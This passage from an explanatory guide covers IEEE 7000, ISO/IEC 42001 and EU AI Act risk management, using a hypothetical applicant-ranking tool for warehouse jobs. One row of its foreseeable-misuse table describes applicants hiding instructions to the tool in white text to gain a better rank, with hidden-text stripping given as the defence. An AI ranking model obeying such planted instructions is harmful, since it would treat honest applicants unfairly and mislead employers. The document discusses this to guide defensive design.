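Some suppliers object that their technology is too general for them to state a context of use. Image-recognition software, for example, may end up in cancer screening or in military drones. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, recommend describing contexts as early as possible, and at the latest when someone trains the system for a known industry or applies it there. The ranking tool reached that point when the company trained it on warehouse records. Spiekermann and Winkler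 also recommend describing the context again after deployment, because only real use will reveal everything that is ethically relevant. The EU's AI Act gives a similar role to the "intended purpose" that a provider specifies.

### From the context to a ranked list of values

IEEE 7000 has four main processes and a fifth, transparency management, for keeping and sharing the record. In the first process, concept of operations and context exploration, the team sketches how the system will work, including its data flows and the outside services it depends on, and identifies everyone with a stake in it. In the warehouse case, applications might pass through another firm's text-extraction service before reaching the tool. If that firm changes its software without notice, the tool may start to misread foreign certificates, and the company will not know why. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore want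 the team to include its immediate partners in the ethical analysis and to check that it can access their systems. Few cloud services allow that, so a company may have to change supplier or build the component itself.

The main example is a telemedicine start-up that planned to connect patients by video to a general practitioner, who would refer them to a highly rated specialist. The list of 20 stakeholders included students who might want a sick note on exam day, elderly people without internet access, and young doctors whose reputations were not yet good enough for a high rating.

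The second process, value elicitation and prioritisation, starts with three questions for a broad group of stakeholder representatives. Each question comes from a tradition in moral philosophy. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, give them in roughly this form:

- Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences: which human, social, economic or other values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale?
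- Virtue ethics, which is about good character: what would long-term use at scale do to the character of the people affected?
- Duty ethics, which is about principles that everyone should follow: which of the affected values do you consider so important that society should preserve them?

The standard also encourages a fourth question from the local philosophical or spiritual tradition, where the culture has one that the first three miss.

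A trade union official might answer the first question about the ranking tool by saying that if every warehouse in the region buys it, an applicant it wrongly ranks low will be rejected by all of them. This concern arises only because the question is about use at scale, and a trial at a single employer would not have raised it. A recruiter might answer the second question by saying she worries about losing the habit of judging people for herself. A former applicant might answer the third by saying that nobody should lose a job for a reason no person has considered.

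People seldom name values directly. In the telemedicine case, one representative worried that patients might lie on video to get a quick sick note. The analysts took accountability from that remark, which the representative had mentioned, and also inferred honesty. IEEE calls the specialist who does this sorting a value lead. In the telemedicine case, the sorting took several days and reduced 467 positive and negative items to 14 groups.

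Each group has a core value, such as privacy, which people want for its own sake. It also has value qualities, which the standard calls "value demonstrators", that show whether the core value is present or lacking. For privacy, these might include data security and anonymity. Engineers cannot build a core value directly, but they can build features that support or hinder it, such as encryption. The standard calls such a feature a value disposition.

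Top management then ranks the core values together with stakeholder representatives. IEEE 7000 gives seven criteria for the ranking, which Spiekermann and Winkler quote. In short:

1. Stakeholders accept that the system is good for society and does no unnecessary harm.
2. The organisation does not treat people merely as a means.
3. Its leaders can answer for the ranking by their own principles.
4. The ranking respects any ethical principles the organisation has published.
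5. The organisation can commit to it in its business mission.
6. It protects the environment as far as possible.
7. The organisation has considered existing ethical guidelines.

The team also checks the ranking against the law and human rights agreements. According to the 2020 article, the right outcome is sometimes to drop the product.

For the method's philosophy, Spiekermann and Winkler follow Max Scheler, an early twentieth-century German philosopher who held that values exist independently of anyone's opinion and form a natural hierarchy. On that view, respect ranks above efficiency, so a team that has to choose between them does not face a real dilemma. Many philosophers would reject both the independence of values and the hierarchy. A team can still follow the steps without accepting either idea, but it should expect harder arguments about the ranking than the theory predicts.

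The telemedicine case also shows how much the product depends on the ranking of values, since the same stakeholders and 14 groups of values could lead to two different designs. The researchers advised the chief executive to put doctors' shared knowledge first, which would have made the product a secure platform where doctors exchange patient data and help each other with difficult diagnoses. He preferred equality of access to good specialists, which called for a simple referral desk that stores as little data as possible.

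### Two requirements for the warehouse tool

In the third process, the team first consults law and research to find what stakeholders missed. For example, people who talk about privacy rarely mention data portability, although European data protection law gives them a right to it. The team then turns each value quality into one or more ethical value requirements, which can be technical or organisational.

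Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of a requirement that users can consent to data processing in an easy and informed way, where "informed" means that laypeople can access the information instantly and understand it. They recommend adding a testable threshold. Without one, a company can formally meet the requirement with a long legal text that hardly anyone reads.

The fourth process, risk-based design, asks what could stop each requirement from being met. The team lists realistic threats and chooses a control for each, goes deeper where health or other critical values are at stake, and records the risk that remains. All of this goes into a value register, where numbered entries lead from each core value to its controls. Two entries for the ranking tool might read:

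| Step | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Core value | Fairness | Accountability |
| Value quality | Training counts wherever the applicant received it | A person considers every rejection |
| Ethical value requirement | The tool shortlists qualified applicants at similar rates whether they trained in the country or abroad | A recruiter who can reverse the result reads each rejected application before the applicant gets an answer |
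| Threshold | Rates within five percentage points of each other | At most 60 rejections per recruiter per day; each quarter, recruiters rescue at least 18 of 20 suitable applications planted among the rejections |
| Threat | An update stops the tool from recognising foreign forklift licences | A recruiter with a deadline approves rejections unread |
| Control | The company runs a set of foreign licences through each release before shipping it | The software has no button for bulk approval; the employer budgets time for the reading |

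The first threshold looks easy to check, but it needs a large test. Suppose the tool really shortlists 80% of qualified applicants in both groups. With n qualified applicants in each group, chance alone will produce a measured gap that stays, 95% of the time, within

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n).

For n = 400 this margin is about 5.5 percentage points, so a tool that treats the groups equally would fail the test about one time in thirteen. A tool that treats them unequally could also pass by chance. With 3,000 in each group the margin shrinks to about 2 points, and a measured gap of 5 points would be good evidence of a real difference. The register should therefore include the size of the test as well as the threshold.

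The second requirement is mostly organisational. At five minutes each, 60 rejections take five hours. A recruiter with 400 rejections would need nearly seven working days, so an employer who wants them done within a week has to assign a second person. The company that sells the tool cannot hire that person, but it can put the limit in its contract and software and state in the context description that the claim depends on that limit.

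### Why the requirements do not fit the landlord

The landlord cannot test the first requirement, because it compares shortlisting rates among qualified applicants, and "qualified" means fit for warehouse work. Redefining it as "likely to pay the rent" would create a new requirement, which would need new data and could be unfair in new ways. The comparison between people trained at home and abroad would probably not be the most important one for housing. Nobody has asked housing applicants what matters to them, and they might care more about how the tool treats families with children or people who live on benefits.

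The landlord can meet the second requirement, so its failure is less obvious, but it protects tenants much less than it protected warehouse applicants. If 80 people apply for one flat, the landlord can read the 79 rejected applications in two days, well within the daily limit. But a recruiter filling fifty warehouse jobs can usually reinstate a suitable applicant without taking a job from anyone else, whereas the landlord can only replace one tenant with another. The landlord also has a personal stake in the result, and no colleague checks the decision.

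Other values would be missing altogether. Prospective tenants may have to hand over bank statements, which makes privacy more pressing than it was for a forklift driver. If the company wants to sell to landlords, it should repeat the first process with tenants taking part. IEEE 7000 allows for this, since teams can apply it to existing systems as well as new ones. For example, *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) started from conversations with a career-counselling chatbot and used the method to find out which values mattered and how the chatbot undermined them.

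### What a claim of conformance covers

Clause 4 of IEEE 7000 deals with conformance, and clause 5.2 with the "specified context of use". Clause 1.5 defines "shall" as marking requirements that users must follow strictly to conform, while "should" marks a recommendation. Clause 1.3 ties the standard's processes to "a system intended for a given context". A claim of conformance therefore covers the mandatory parts of the process, as an organisation carried them out for a particular system.

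An auditor can check whether the company described the context, consulted stakeholders, ranked the values, wrote requirements and traced them into the design. If the company took these steps for warehouse recruitment, the claim does not apply to the hospital or the landlord.

Even for the warehouse, a conforming process does not make the tool ethical. Clause 1.3 states that use of the standard "cannot guarantee" an ethical system, since the result depends on the moral abilities and choices of the people who apply it and on whether the organisation follows through. The standard does not prescribe what is ethical or give specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy. A properly conducted process could have produced either of the start-up's two rankings, so a patient could not have known from conformance which product to expect.

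Safety is even further outside what the claim covers. IEEE leaves health, security and safety largely to other standards, and a notice at the front of the document states that IEEE standards "do not guarantee or ensure safety, security, health, or environmental protection". ISO/IEC/IEEE also carry a notice that complying with an IEEE standard does not amount to complying with regulations. Following the process for one product also does not show that the organisation behaves ethically elsewhere.

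Clause 1.3 also describes the standard as most applicable where the builder knows the context, or at least the typical uses. Clause 1.4 lists an AI chat system for a specific purpose, such as medical advice or language teaching, as a good fit, and a generic camera system or a computer chip with many uses as a poor fit.

The claim is still informative, because a company that conforms has had to write down its value choices. The fifth process, transparency management, is intended to let users, auditors and government agencies see them. An applicants' association could ask why the company chose five percentage points and who approved the figure. A supplier that has only published a list of principles may have no answer to either question.

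*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), which compares several ethics frameworks, describes the IEEE 7000 series as voluntary and centred on developers. It rates the series as covering data and training fully but deployment and monitoring only partially, so a buyer should ask separately what the supplier has checked since launch.

### How well the method finds values

Most of the evidence comes from the Vienna University of Economics and Business, and from people with a stake in the result. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote IEEE 7000 and the main author of its first drafts, and Till Winkler was a member of the group. Their involvement means they know the method unusually well, but it also makes independent studies desirable.

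Their best-known example concerns a system for tracking customers inside a fashion store for older people. One group of students read a list of ethical principles that included privacy, then named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. A second group skipped the list and talked to elderly customers in the store. This group concluded that helpfulness was the most important value, because customers wanted staff to come quickly and minded less about privacy if they got quick help in return.

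Spiekermann and Winkler take this as a warning that lists can steer people's thinking. They may be right, but the groups differed both in whether they used a list and in whether they visited the store, so the visit alone could explain the result. The article does not report how many students took part or how many customers they met. The example is better evidence for visiting the place where a system will operate. It also shows that a visit is not enough, because customers who welcome tracking may not know what else a retailer could do with the data. The method deals with this at the ranking stage, where the check against the law should put privacy back near the top.

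The same article reports that stakeholders in three case studies found an average of 16 to 19 values each. That figure comes from Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), *The Power of Ethics*, where the stakeholders were 71 master's students in information systems. Each student worked on a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or the telemedicine service. They first drew up a conventional product roadmap, a plan of features based on technology, competitors and customer needs. After a six-hour introduction to the three ethical theories, they analysed the same product again with the three questions.

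| Average per participant or team | Product roadmap | Added by the three questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that involve a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible adverse effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholder groups | 2.3 | 4.9 |

Bednar and Spiekermann counted an idea in the second column only if the participant had not already raised it in the first, which lowers the ethical method's count. Other features of the study favour the ethical method. Every student did the roadmap first, so they knew the product better by the second task. Only the ethical task included direct questions about harm, which probably explains much of the contrast between zero and ten. The telemedicine students worked in 18 teams, so their average of about 19 ideas per team comes to fewer than ten per student.

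The utilitarian, virtue and duty questions seemed to bring out different ideas. The utilitarian question produced the most ideas, while the virtue question produced 44 of the 47 virtues the students identified. Only about 1% of the value ideas concerned the environment, so a team that relied on these three questions alone could easily overlook a system's energy use.

For the telemedicine start-up, innovation management students identified 54 distinct value violations and 63 positive values, according to the 2022 article. The 2020 article gives totals of 214 and 253, which may include repeats of the same value, so anyone who quotes either pair should say which count it is. The company's business plan had listed 12 values, mostly familiar ones such as efficiency and convenience.

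All these figures measure how many concerns people can think of. The student study did not test whether the predicted harms occurred, or whether products designed this way treated people better. There is little evidence from practical use beyond testimony. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said in an interview that the method would change 80 to 85% of how one designs a system, and that he would use it again. For the ranking tool, the evidence supports using the three questions to find problems that a feature plan would miss, but it does not yet show that a tool is fairer because its makers used IEEE 7000.

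### Transparency, bias and the CertifAIEd mark

Two related standards make the context more specific. IEEE 7001 sets out levels of transparency for groups such as users, bystanders and accident investigators, so a team has to decide how much each group needs to know in its setting. A recruiter may need to see why the tool ranked one applicant above another, while an investigator would need logs. IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias, calls for developers to establish and communicate the limits within which they designed and validated an algorithm. In the warehouse case, that would mean telling buyers that the limits are 40% to 60% qualified applicants.

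IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, which assesses AI systems against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The criteria come from an analysis of drivers, which promote a quality, and inhibitors, which undermine it. For accountability in the ranking tool, a driver might be a named manager who answers for every rejection, and an inhibitor might be a contract under which the supplier and the employer each hold the other responsible.

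A buyer who sees the mark should ask for the assessors' findings and the context of use they considered. A tool may need less scrutiny when it is used to sort applications for a summer job than when it is used to decide who gets a home.

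## Deciding on residual risk and preparing for unforeseen uses

Controls rarely remove a risk completely. Recruiters who read every rejection will still miss some suitable applicants, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001, IEEE 7000 and the EU AI Act handle that decision differently. None of them can extend the decision to a use that nobody has thought of, so an organisation needs other measures for unforeseen uses.

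### The steps of the decision

1. The team lists the intended uses and the foreseeable misuse.
2. It estimates the risk of each: how likely the harm is, how severe, and who would suffer it.
3. It applies measures to reduce the risk.
4. It estimates the risk again and compares what remains with its risk criteria, the thresholds that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk.
5. Someone with the authority to do so accepts the residual risk, and the team records the name, the date, the product version, the figures and the reasons.

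If too much risk remains at step 4, the team goes back to step 3, narrows the intended use or drops the product. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists similar options: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. Transferring risk needs care because insurance may cover the company's legal costs but still leave a rejected applicant without the job.

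For the first step, the team can take the context-of-use description line by line and ask what would lead an ordinary person to depart from it. In CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard meant to support the AI Act, foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional. It can also come from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A list for the ranking tool might begin like this:

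| Line of the description | Foreseeable misuse | Why it would happen | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained recruiters | A temporary worker uses a colleague's login | Someone is ill during the Christmas rush | Personal accounts that open only after training |
| Typed applications | Staff scan handwritten forms and paste in the text | Some depots still use paper | Applicants type into the tool's own form |
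| A recruiter reads every rejection | The recruiter approves them unread | A deadline | The tool holds each answer until someone has opened the application |
| Applications describe the applicant | An applicant hides instructions to the tool in white text | A better rank | The tool strips out hidden text and alerts the recruiter |

A supplier cannot avoid responsibility for a misuse by leaving it off the list, because the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse by what can result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. The Act's definition of intended purpose also covers uses described in promotional and sales materials, so a brochure aimed at landlords would be enough to make tenant selection an intended use.

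For the third step, the European Commission's *Article 9*, the AI Act's article on risk management as amended to July 2026, sets an order for the measures. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then controls the risks it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers (the organisations that use the system) information and, where appropriate, training. This order makes sense because a warning about unread rejections has no effect if a recruiter ignores it. Providers must also consider how measures interact. For example, if the tool explains each ranking, recruiters may trust it more and read less.

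### What 200 wrongful rejections amount to

Suppose the company's customers use the tool to screen 40,000 warehouse job applications a year, each from a different person. Half the applicants are qualified, and the tool leaves 20% of those, or 4,000 people, off the shortlist. Recruiters review the rejections and return 95% of the 4,000 to the shortlist. The other 200 lose the chance of a job they could have done, so 0.5% of all applications are wrongly rejected.

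The company's limit is 1%, so it accepts this risk. A competitor sells an identical tool but has a limit of 0.2%, or 80 people, so it must reduce the risk further. It could improve the tool until it misses 8% of qualified applicants instead of 20%, or help recruiters find 98% of the ones it misses instead of 95%. It could also ask customers to have a second recruiter reread the 18,200 applications that are still rejected. At 60 a day, that takes about 300 working days a year. If the second recruiter finds half of the qualified applicants the first one missed, 100 are still rejected, which is over the limit.

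The comparison looks simple, but a bare percentage leaves a lot open.

- **What the rate is a share of.** The 200 people are 0.5% of applications but 1% of qualified applicants. If only a tenth of the applicants were qualified, the same tool and recruiters would wrongly reject 40 people. That is 0.1% of applications, which meets even the competitor's limit, although a qualified person's chance of wrongful rejection is still 1%.
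- **Who the people are.** Suppose 10,000 of the applicants trained abroad and account for 120 of the 200 wrongful rejections. Their rate is 1.2%, compared with about 0.27% for everyone else. The company meets its limit overall but exceeds it for this group.
- **How good the estimate is.** If the 0.5% comes from 10 errors in a test of 2,000 applications, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24% to 0.92%, or roughly 100 to 370 people a year. The company can be fairly confident that it meets a limit of 1%, but it could not say the same of a limit of 0.6%.
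- **Whether the figure includes misuse.** If recruiters approve rejections unread for just one month of the year, that month adds about 333 wrongful rejections to the 183 from the other eleven. The total is about 517 people, or 1.3%, which is over the company's limit.

Severity also matters. An applicant rejected by every warehouse in the region is much worse off than one rejected for a single job, but a limit on the error rate would not reflect the difference.

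### Who sets the limit and who accepts the rest

Under clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 (also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System*, 2024), the organisation sets its own risk criteria. Under clause 6.1.3, "the designated management" must approve the risk treatment plan and the acceptance of residual risks. Clause 6.1.4 also requires an impact assessment of how deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. This assessment must consider the specific technical and societal context of the deployment, and the organisation must take the results into account in its risk assessment.

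The standard defines risk broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative. It requires the organisation to identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, so a missed sales target could count. The organisation must still assess consequences for individuals and societies, and a note lets it adopt a definition of risk from a relevant sector, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51.

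In IEEE 7000, the team chooses a control for each threat to an ethical value requirement. Spiekermann and Winkler describe a standard path and a deeper one. The team documents residual risk on the deeper path, which it takes when particularly critical values such as health or security are at stake, when the system is particularly risky, or when a regulator demands an impact assessment. On this path, the team examines the possible damage and probability of each threat before it chooses controls. A tool that affects people's livelihoods probably belongs here. For a product on the standard path, a buyer may find threats and controls in the value register but no statement of the remaining risk.

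The AI Act applies to the ranking tool if the company sells it in the EU. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues note in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) that the Act lists systems for filtering job applications as high-risk. They worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements into questions for builders of recruitment systems. They consider meeting the technical requirements only a first level of conformity, because full compliance also depends on how the organisation runs the system.

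Article 9 requires that the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes this judgement or set a limit. The draft European standard has the provider set objective criteria, with separate processes for individual and overall residual risk, but specifies no acceptable levels. The draft is not yet final. The public enquiry on its German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ran until 11 November 2026.

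| | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE 7000 | AI Act, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | The organisation's AI objectives, with consequences for individuals and societies | Each ethical value requirement | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Who sets the limit | The organisation | The project team, through the thresholds in its requirements | The provider, according to the draft European standard |
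| Who accepts the rest | Designated management | Spiekermann and Winkler describe documentation, but no separate act of acceptance | Article 9 names nobody; the provider is responsible for compliance |
| When to document it | For every risk treatment | On the deeper path | Throughout the system's life |

Article 9 is unclear about whether providers must act on the risks of foreseeable misuse. They have to evaluate these risks, but the clause requiring them to adopt measures refers only to risks that arise when people use the system as intended. A later paragraph refers to reducing all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated. The criteria in the draft standard also cover foreseeable misuse. A provider that relied on the narrower clause to do nothing about unread rejections would be taking a considerable legal risk.

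In all three, applicants bear a risk that someone else accepts. IEEE 7000 at least includes stakeholder representatives in ranking values. NIST wants developers to document residual risks to a system's buyers and end users, but a rejected applicant is neither. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) stresses the difference between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. People may put up with a risk because they do not know about it or have no choice, but that does not justify it. A manager's signature usefully records who took responsibility for the 200 rejections, but it cannot show that the applicants would have agreed.

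### Whether both firms could conform

The company and its competitor could both conform to ISO/IEC 42001. Each has criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk, and the standard gives no maximum. An auditor who thinks 200 people is too many has no clause to cite against the 1% limit by itself. But the auditor, who works from the firm's records, could object to several other things:

- The limit contradicts the firm's own AI policy, for instance a promise that no qualified applicant will lose out because of the software.
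- The firm counted the cost to itself and ignored the consequences for applicants.
- The impact assessment leaves out unread rejections, which anyone could have predicted.
- A product manager accepted the residual risk without authority from management.
- Two teams assessed the same tool and got very different rates because nobody had defined a wrongful rejection. Clause 6.1.2 calls for a process that can produce consistent, valid and comparable results.
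- The firm ignored employment law, although its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements.

Suppose the company began with a limit of 0.2%, saw the test result and then raised the limit to 1%. ISO/IEC 42001 does not forbid an organisation from revising its criteria, though an auditor should ask who approved the change and why. Article 9 is stricter because it requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand.

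The standard's guidance suggests that organisations choose acceptable values with the help of domain experts and by considering what interested parties expect relative to existing practice without AI. An auditor can therefore ask how the tool's error rate compares with that of recruiters working without it. If those recruiters wrongly rejected 0.3% of applications, the tool adds 80 wrongful rejections a year, but if they wrongly rejected 2%, it prevents 600. A firm that has never measured its old process can't tell which is true. However, an organisation may replace this guidance with its own approach and need not justify doing so in its statement of applicability, the list of controls it applies.

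The AI Act may require the company to reduce risk below its own limit. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets Article 9 using the principle from safety regulation that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, a provider would have to keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If even state-of-the-art measures could not bring the risk to an acceptable level, the provider should not deploy the system.

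Under this interpretation, the company could not stop at 0.5% just because it had chosen a limit of 1%. The second reading takes about 300 working days and spares 100 people, or three days' work for each. It would be hard to call three days' pay grossly disproportionate to somebody's chance of a job. But the principle is Teichmann's interpretation, and Article 9 does not use the phrase. Teichmann also notes that the Act has no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and expects standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time.

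Early experience suggests that many organisations struggle well before they reach such questions. *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001*, by Adams for the British Standards Institution, reports that early adopters found it hard to quantify AI risks because the consequences of a particular use were not always clear. Some had set up risk committees, and many ran pilots before release. They also thought that controls should reflect their own appetite for risk, which is consistent with clause 6.1.1 but gives an applicant little reassurance.

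### Searching for hazards that nobody has listed

A risk assessment covers only the uses and hazards on its list. Suppose a charity that trains refugees takes over a warehouse firm's licence and uses the tool to choose who gets a place on a forklift course. The company's risk assessment neither lists this use nor excludes it. The applications look much like the ones in the warehouse test, but the tool favours people with experience, so the places go to the applicants who need the course least.

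Car makers have a standard for part of this problem. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle has broken, for example when a camera works as designed but does not recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. It covers foreseeable misuse by drivers as well. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them:

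| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | The developer confirms that the function works | Of little concern |
| Hazardous | The developer tests the scenario and improves or restricts the function | The developer searches for such scenarios with varied driving, simulation and field data |

The aim is to shrink both groups of hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. When a hazard is discovered, it moves to the known group and engineers can work on it. It is hard to know when to stop searching, because nobody can count the scenarios they have not found.

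Statistics can help estimate how often a system will meet unfamiliar kinds of input. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose an assessor sorts 10,000 warehouse applications by format and finds 30 formats that occur only once. The chance that the next application has a new format is then about 30/10,000, or 0.3%. If the company receives 40,000 applications a year, it can expect about 120 in new formats. This estimate doesn't cover how many of those the tool would misread.

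The estimate works only while applications keep coming from the same source. It would not have helped with the charity, because the charity's purpose is new even though its applications have familiar formats.

### Noticing a problem and stopping it

UL 4600 is a US safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, first published in 2020. It relies heavily on feedback after release. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe in a stated environment. The developer also chooses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if part of the argument were wrong. When an indicator crosses its limit, or an incident reveals something missing from the argument, the developer has to correct the product or the argument.

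The same idea suits the ranking tool. The company's case rests partly on the claim that a recruiter reads every rejected application. A simple indicator is how long each application stays open on the screen. If the median falls to eight seconds, the claim is almost certainly false. The company can learn this without waiting for complaints, which are an especially poor signal here because rejected applicants seldom know that they were suitable.

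Even a direct check can miss a large drop in performance. The tool's requirement was that recruiters rescue at least 18 of 20 suitable applications planted among the rejections each quarter. If their true rescue rate is 95%, they pass about 92% of the time. If it falls to 80%, wrongful rejections rise from 200 to 800 a year, yet the recruiters still pass about 20% of the time. The company would need to plant more applications to detect such a decline reliably.

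ISO/IEC 42001 also has controls for monitoring. Its guidance suggests that organisations log outputs outside the intended range of operation, let outsiders report adverse impacts such as unfairness, and plan how to roll back a system or switch off features. An organisation "should" also consider whether uses it did not anticipate are appropriate. Practice seems to lag behind this guidance. Adams found that few early adopters had monitoring structures beyond their existing ones, and that some monitored their AI systems only ad hoc. The British Standards Institution has an interest in the standard's success, so it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

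Once someone notices a problem, the system needs a safe way to stop. IEEE 7009, the *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, addresses this need. According to one summary, it provides a way to test how safely a system fails and to certify the result on a scale from weak to strong. The abstract of the published standard (IEEE, 2024) mentions methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms but not the scale. A buyer told that a product is rated "strong" should therefore ask which procedure produced the rating. NIST's framework also calls for systems that can fail safely, particularly when made to operate beyond the limits of their knowledge.

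How a system can fail safely depends on the context. A delivery robot can often stop. The ranking tool could stop ranking and show applications in the order they arrived, but recruiters would then have to read all 40,000 instead of only the 22,000 rejections. An employer without enough staff to do this would probably resort to skimming, which would bring back the original problem.

### Whether these measures support a claim of safety in unforeseen uses

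Monitoring and fail-safe design limit how many people an unforeseen use can reach and how long it continues, but there is a good argument that they do not make the use safe in the sense of Guide 51. To call a use safe in that sense, someone has to judge that its risk is tolerable, which requires some idea of how likely and how severe the harm is. Nobody has made that judgement for an unforeseen use.

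That limit is worth calculating. If an unforeseen use involves a applications a day, and the company needs d days to notice it and s days to stop it, the number of applications exposed is

a × (d + s).

Suppose the charity processes 50 applications a day. If the company reviews its accounts every three months and takes ten days to act, as many as 5,000 applications could go through the tool. If the software reports a change of licence holder within a day and the company can suspend the account in another day, the number falls to 100. The company could also cap new users at 200 applications until it has confirmed what they are doing, and the cap would apply even if the monitoring failed. None of these figures measures how badly the tool treats applicants.

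Some limits do hold for every use. A robot arm with a very weak motor cannot crush anyone, whatever its owner does with it. But this rules out only some kinds of harm, since the same arm could still knock over a pan of boiling water. *Acceptable Misalignment* treats a residual risk as limited when there are credible limits to the harm the system can produce. Such limits are easier to show for a motor than for a ranking, whose effects depend on how people use it.

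A supplier might also point to years of service with few surprises. The Good–Turing estimate can quantify that evidence, but the evidence is about the uses customers already make of the product, which did not include the charity's.

A quick response is a better defence when the harm can be undone. The charity can choose again if it has not yet announced its decisions, but once the course has begun, the people it turned away have lost their places. When harm is severe and irreversible, a quick response can only protect other people, as when a developer updates a driverless car's software the morning after the car hits a pedestrian.

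So the argument holds, although a supplier can still make useful claims about exposure, such as "no new customer can process more than 200 applications before we check the use". Article 9 is consistent with this because it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. But providers must also evaluate other risks that emerge from data they gather after release. Once the company learns what the charity is doing, it has to deal with that use. It can block the use, exclude it in the instructions and warn customers, or assess it properly. If it decides to offer the tool for choosing trainees, that new purpose may also require a fresh legal assessment.

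## Auditing an AI management system and reading an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The company's staff and procedures affect whether it finds out about a use like the charity's, and what it does next, more than the tool does. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about those procedures. To get one, the company chooses whether to cover some or all of its AI work, lists the controls it applies there, and passes a two-stage audit. The certification body then returns every year and audits the whole system again in the third year.

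### Drawing the boundary

Clause 4.3 of the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) requires the organisation to decide what its AI management system covers and to document that decision. The organisation must also consider the intended purpose of its AI systems and determine its role in relation to each. A company may develop one system, provide another and use a third, and these roles can affect which requirements apply and to what extent.

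A management system can cover only part of a larger company. In that case, "organisation" in the standard means that part, and "top management" means the people who run it. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a single department can qualify. A new firm may also be able to seek certification before it is fully operating, if it can show that its procedures exist. A company with hardly any customers could therefore show a buyer a valid certificate.

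Established companies usually put in scope the AI services that matter most to their customers and other stakeholders, according to BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*. Some cover all their AI services from the start, while others begin with a core set and add more. Only some include the AI their own staff use.

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certification bodies, limits this freedom. Its clauses, reproduced in the NABCB accreditation form, require the certification body to make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The company in the example could leave out an unrelated payroll product, but it could not include the ranking tool's support desk while leaving out the engineers who train the model. The firm that extracts text from applications is outside the boundary, but the company's risk assessment should include the risk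 that this firm changes its software without notice.

Certification bodies also advise on wording. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025) recommends a scope statement that is specific about the users, the organisation's role and who is responsible. On that model, the company might write:

> The AI management system of the company, acting as AI developer and AI provider, for developing and supplying a tool that trained recruiters use to rank applications for warehouse jobs, in accordance with statement of applicability version 3.

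A hospital can see at once that nursing is missing. It would learn less from a scope such as "all AI products supplied to customers", but the broad wording has the advantage of including the landlord's and the charity's uses, so an auditor can ask how the company assessed their impact. Under the narrow wording, the company might argue that those uses are outside the audit, as long as it does not imply that the certificate covers them.

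### The statement of applicability

The statement of applicability lists every control the organisation considers necessary and gives its reasons for including or excluding controls. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 reference controls. The organisation first decides which controls it needs to address its own risks, then checks the annex for any it has missed. It can add its own controls, and it can exclude a control if, for example, its risk assessment shows no need for it and no law or contract requires it.

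Part of the company's statement might look like this, with a last column for the auditor's use:

| Subject of the control | Applied? | The company's reason | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes | An update could stop the tool from recognising foreign licences | Test records for several recent releases |
| Reports of harm from outsiders | Yes | Applicants may notice a problem before recruiters do | What happened to the last ten messages |
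| Suppliers | Yes | Another firm extracts the text from applications | Whether the contract requires notice of changes |
| Cap of 200 applications for new customers (the company's own control) | Yes | A customer may have a purpose that nobody has assessed | Whether the cap works on a new account |
| Responsible use of AI by the company's own staff | No | The company sells the tool but does not use it | How the company recruits its own staff |

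If the auditor finds that the company's personnel department uses the tool to rank job applicants, the reason given for the last exclusion is false. The company is then also a user of AI, a role it left out of its scope.

A buyer can learn much more from the statement of applicability than from the certificate, because the statement should reflect all the risks the organisation has identified and its measures against them. But the standard requires the organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so a supplier may refuse to share them or ask for a confidentiality agreement first. The certificate must at least give the version of the statement it is based on. If the company later drops the cap on new customers, the version listed on an old certificate no longer describes its controls.

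### The two-stage audit

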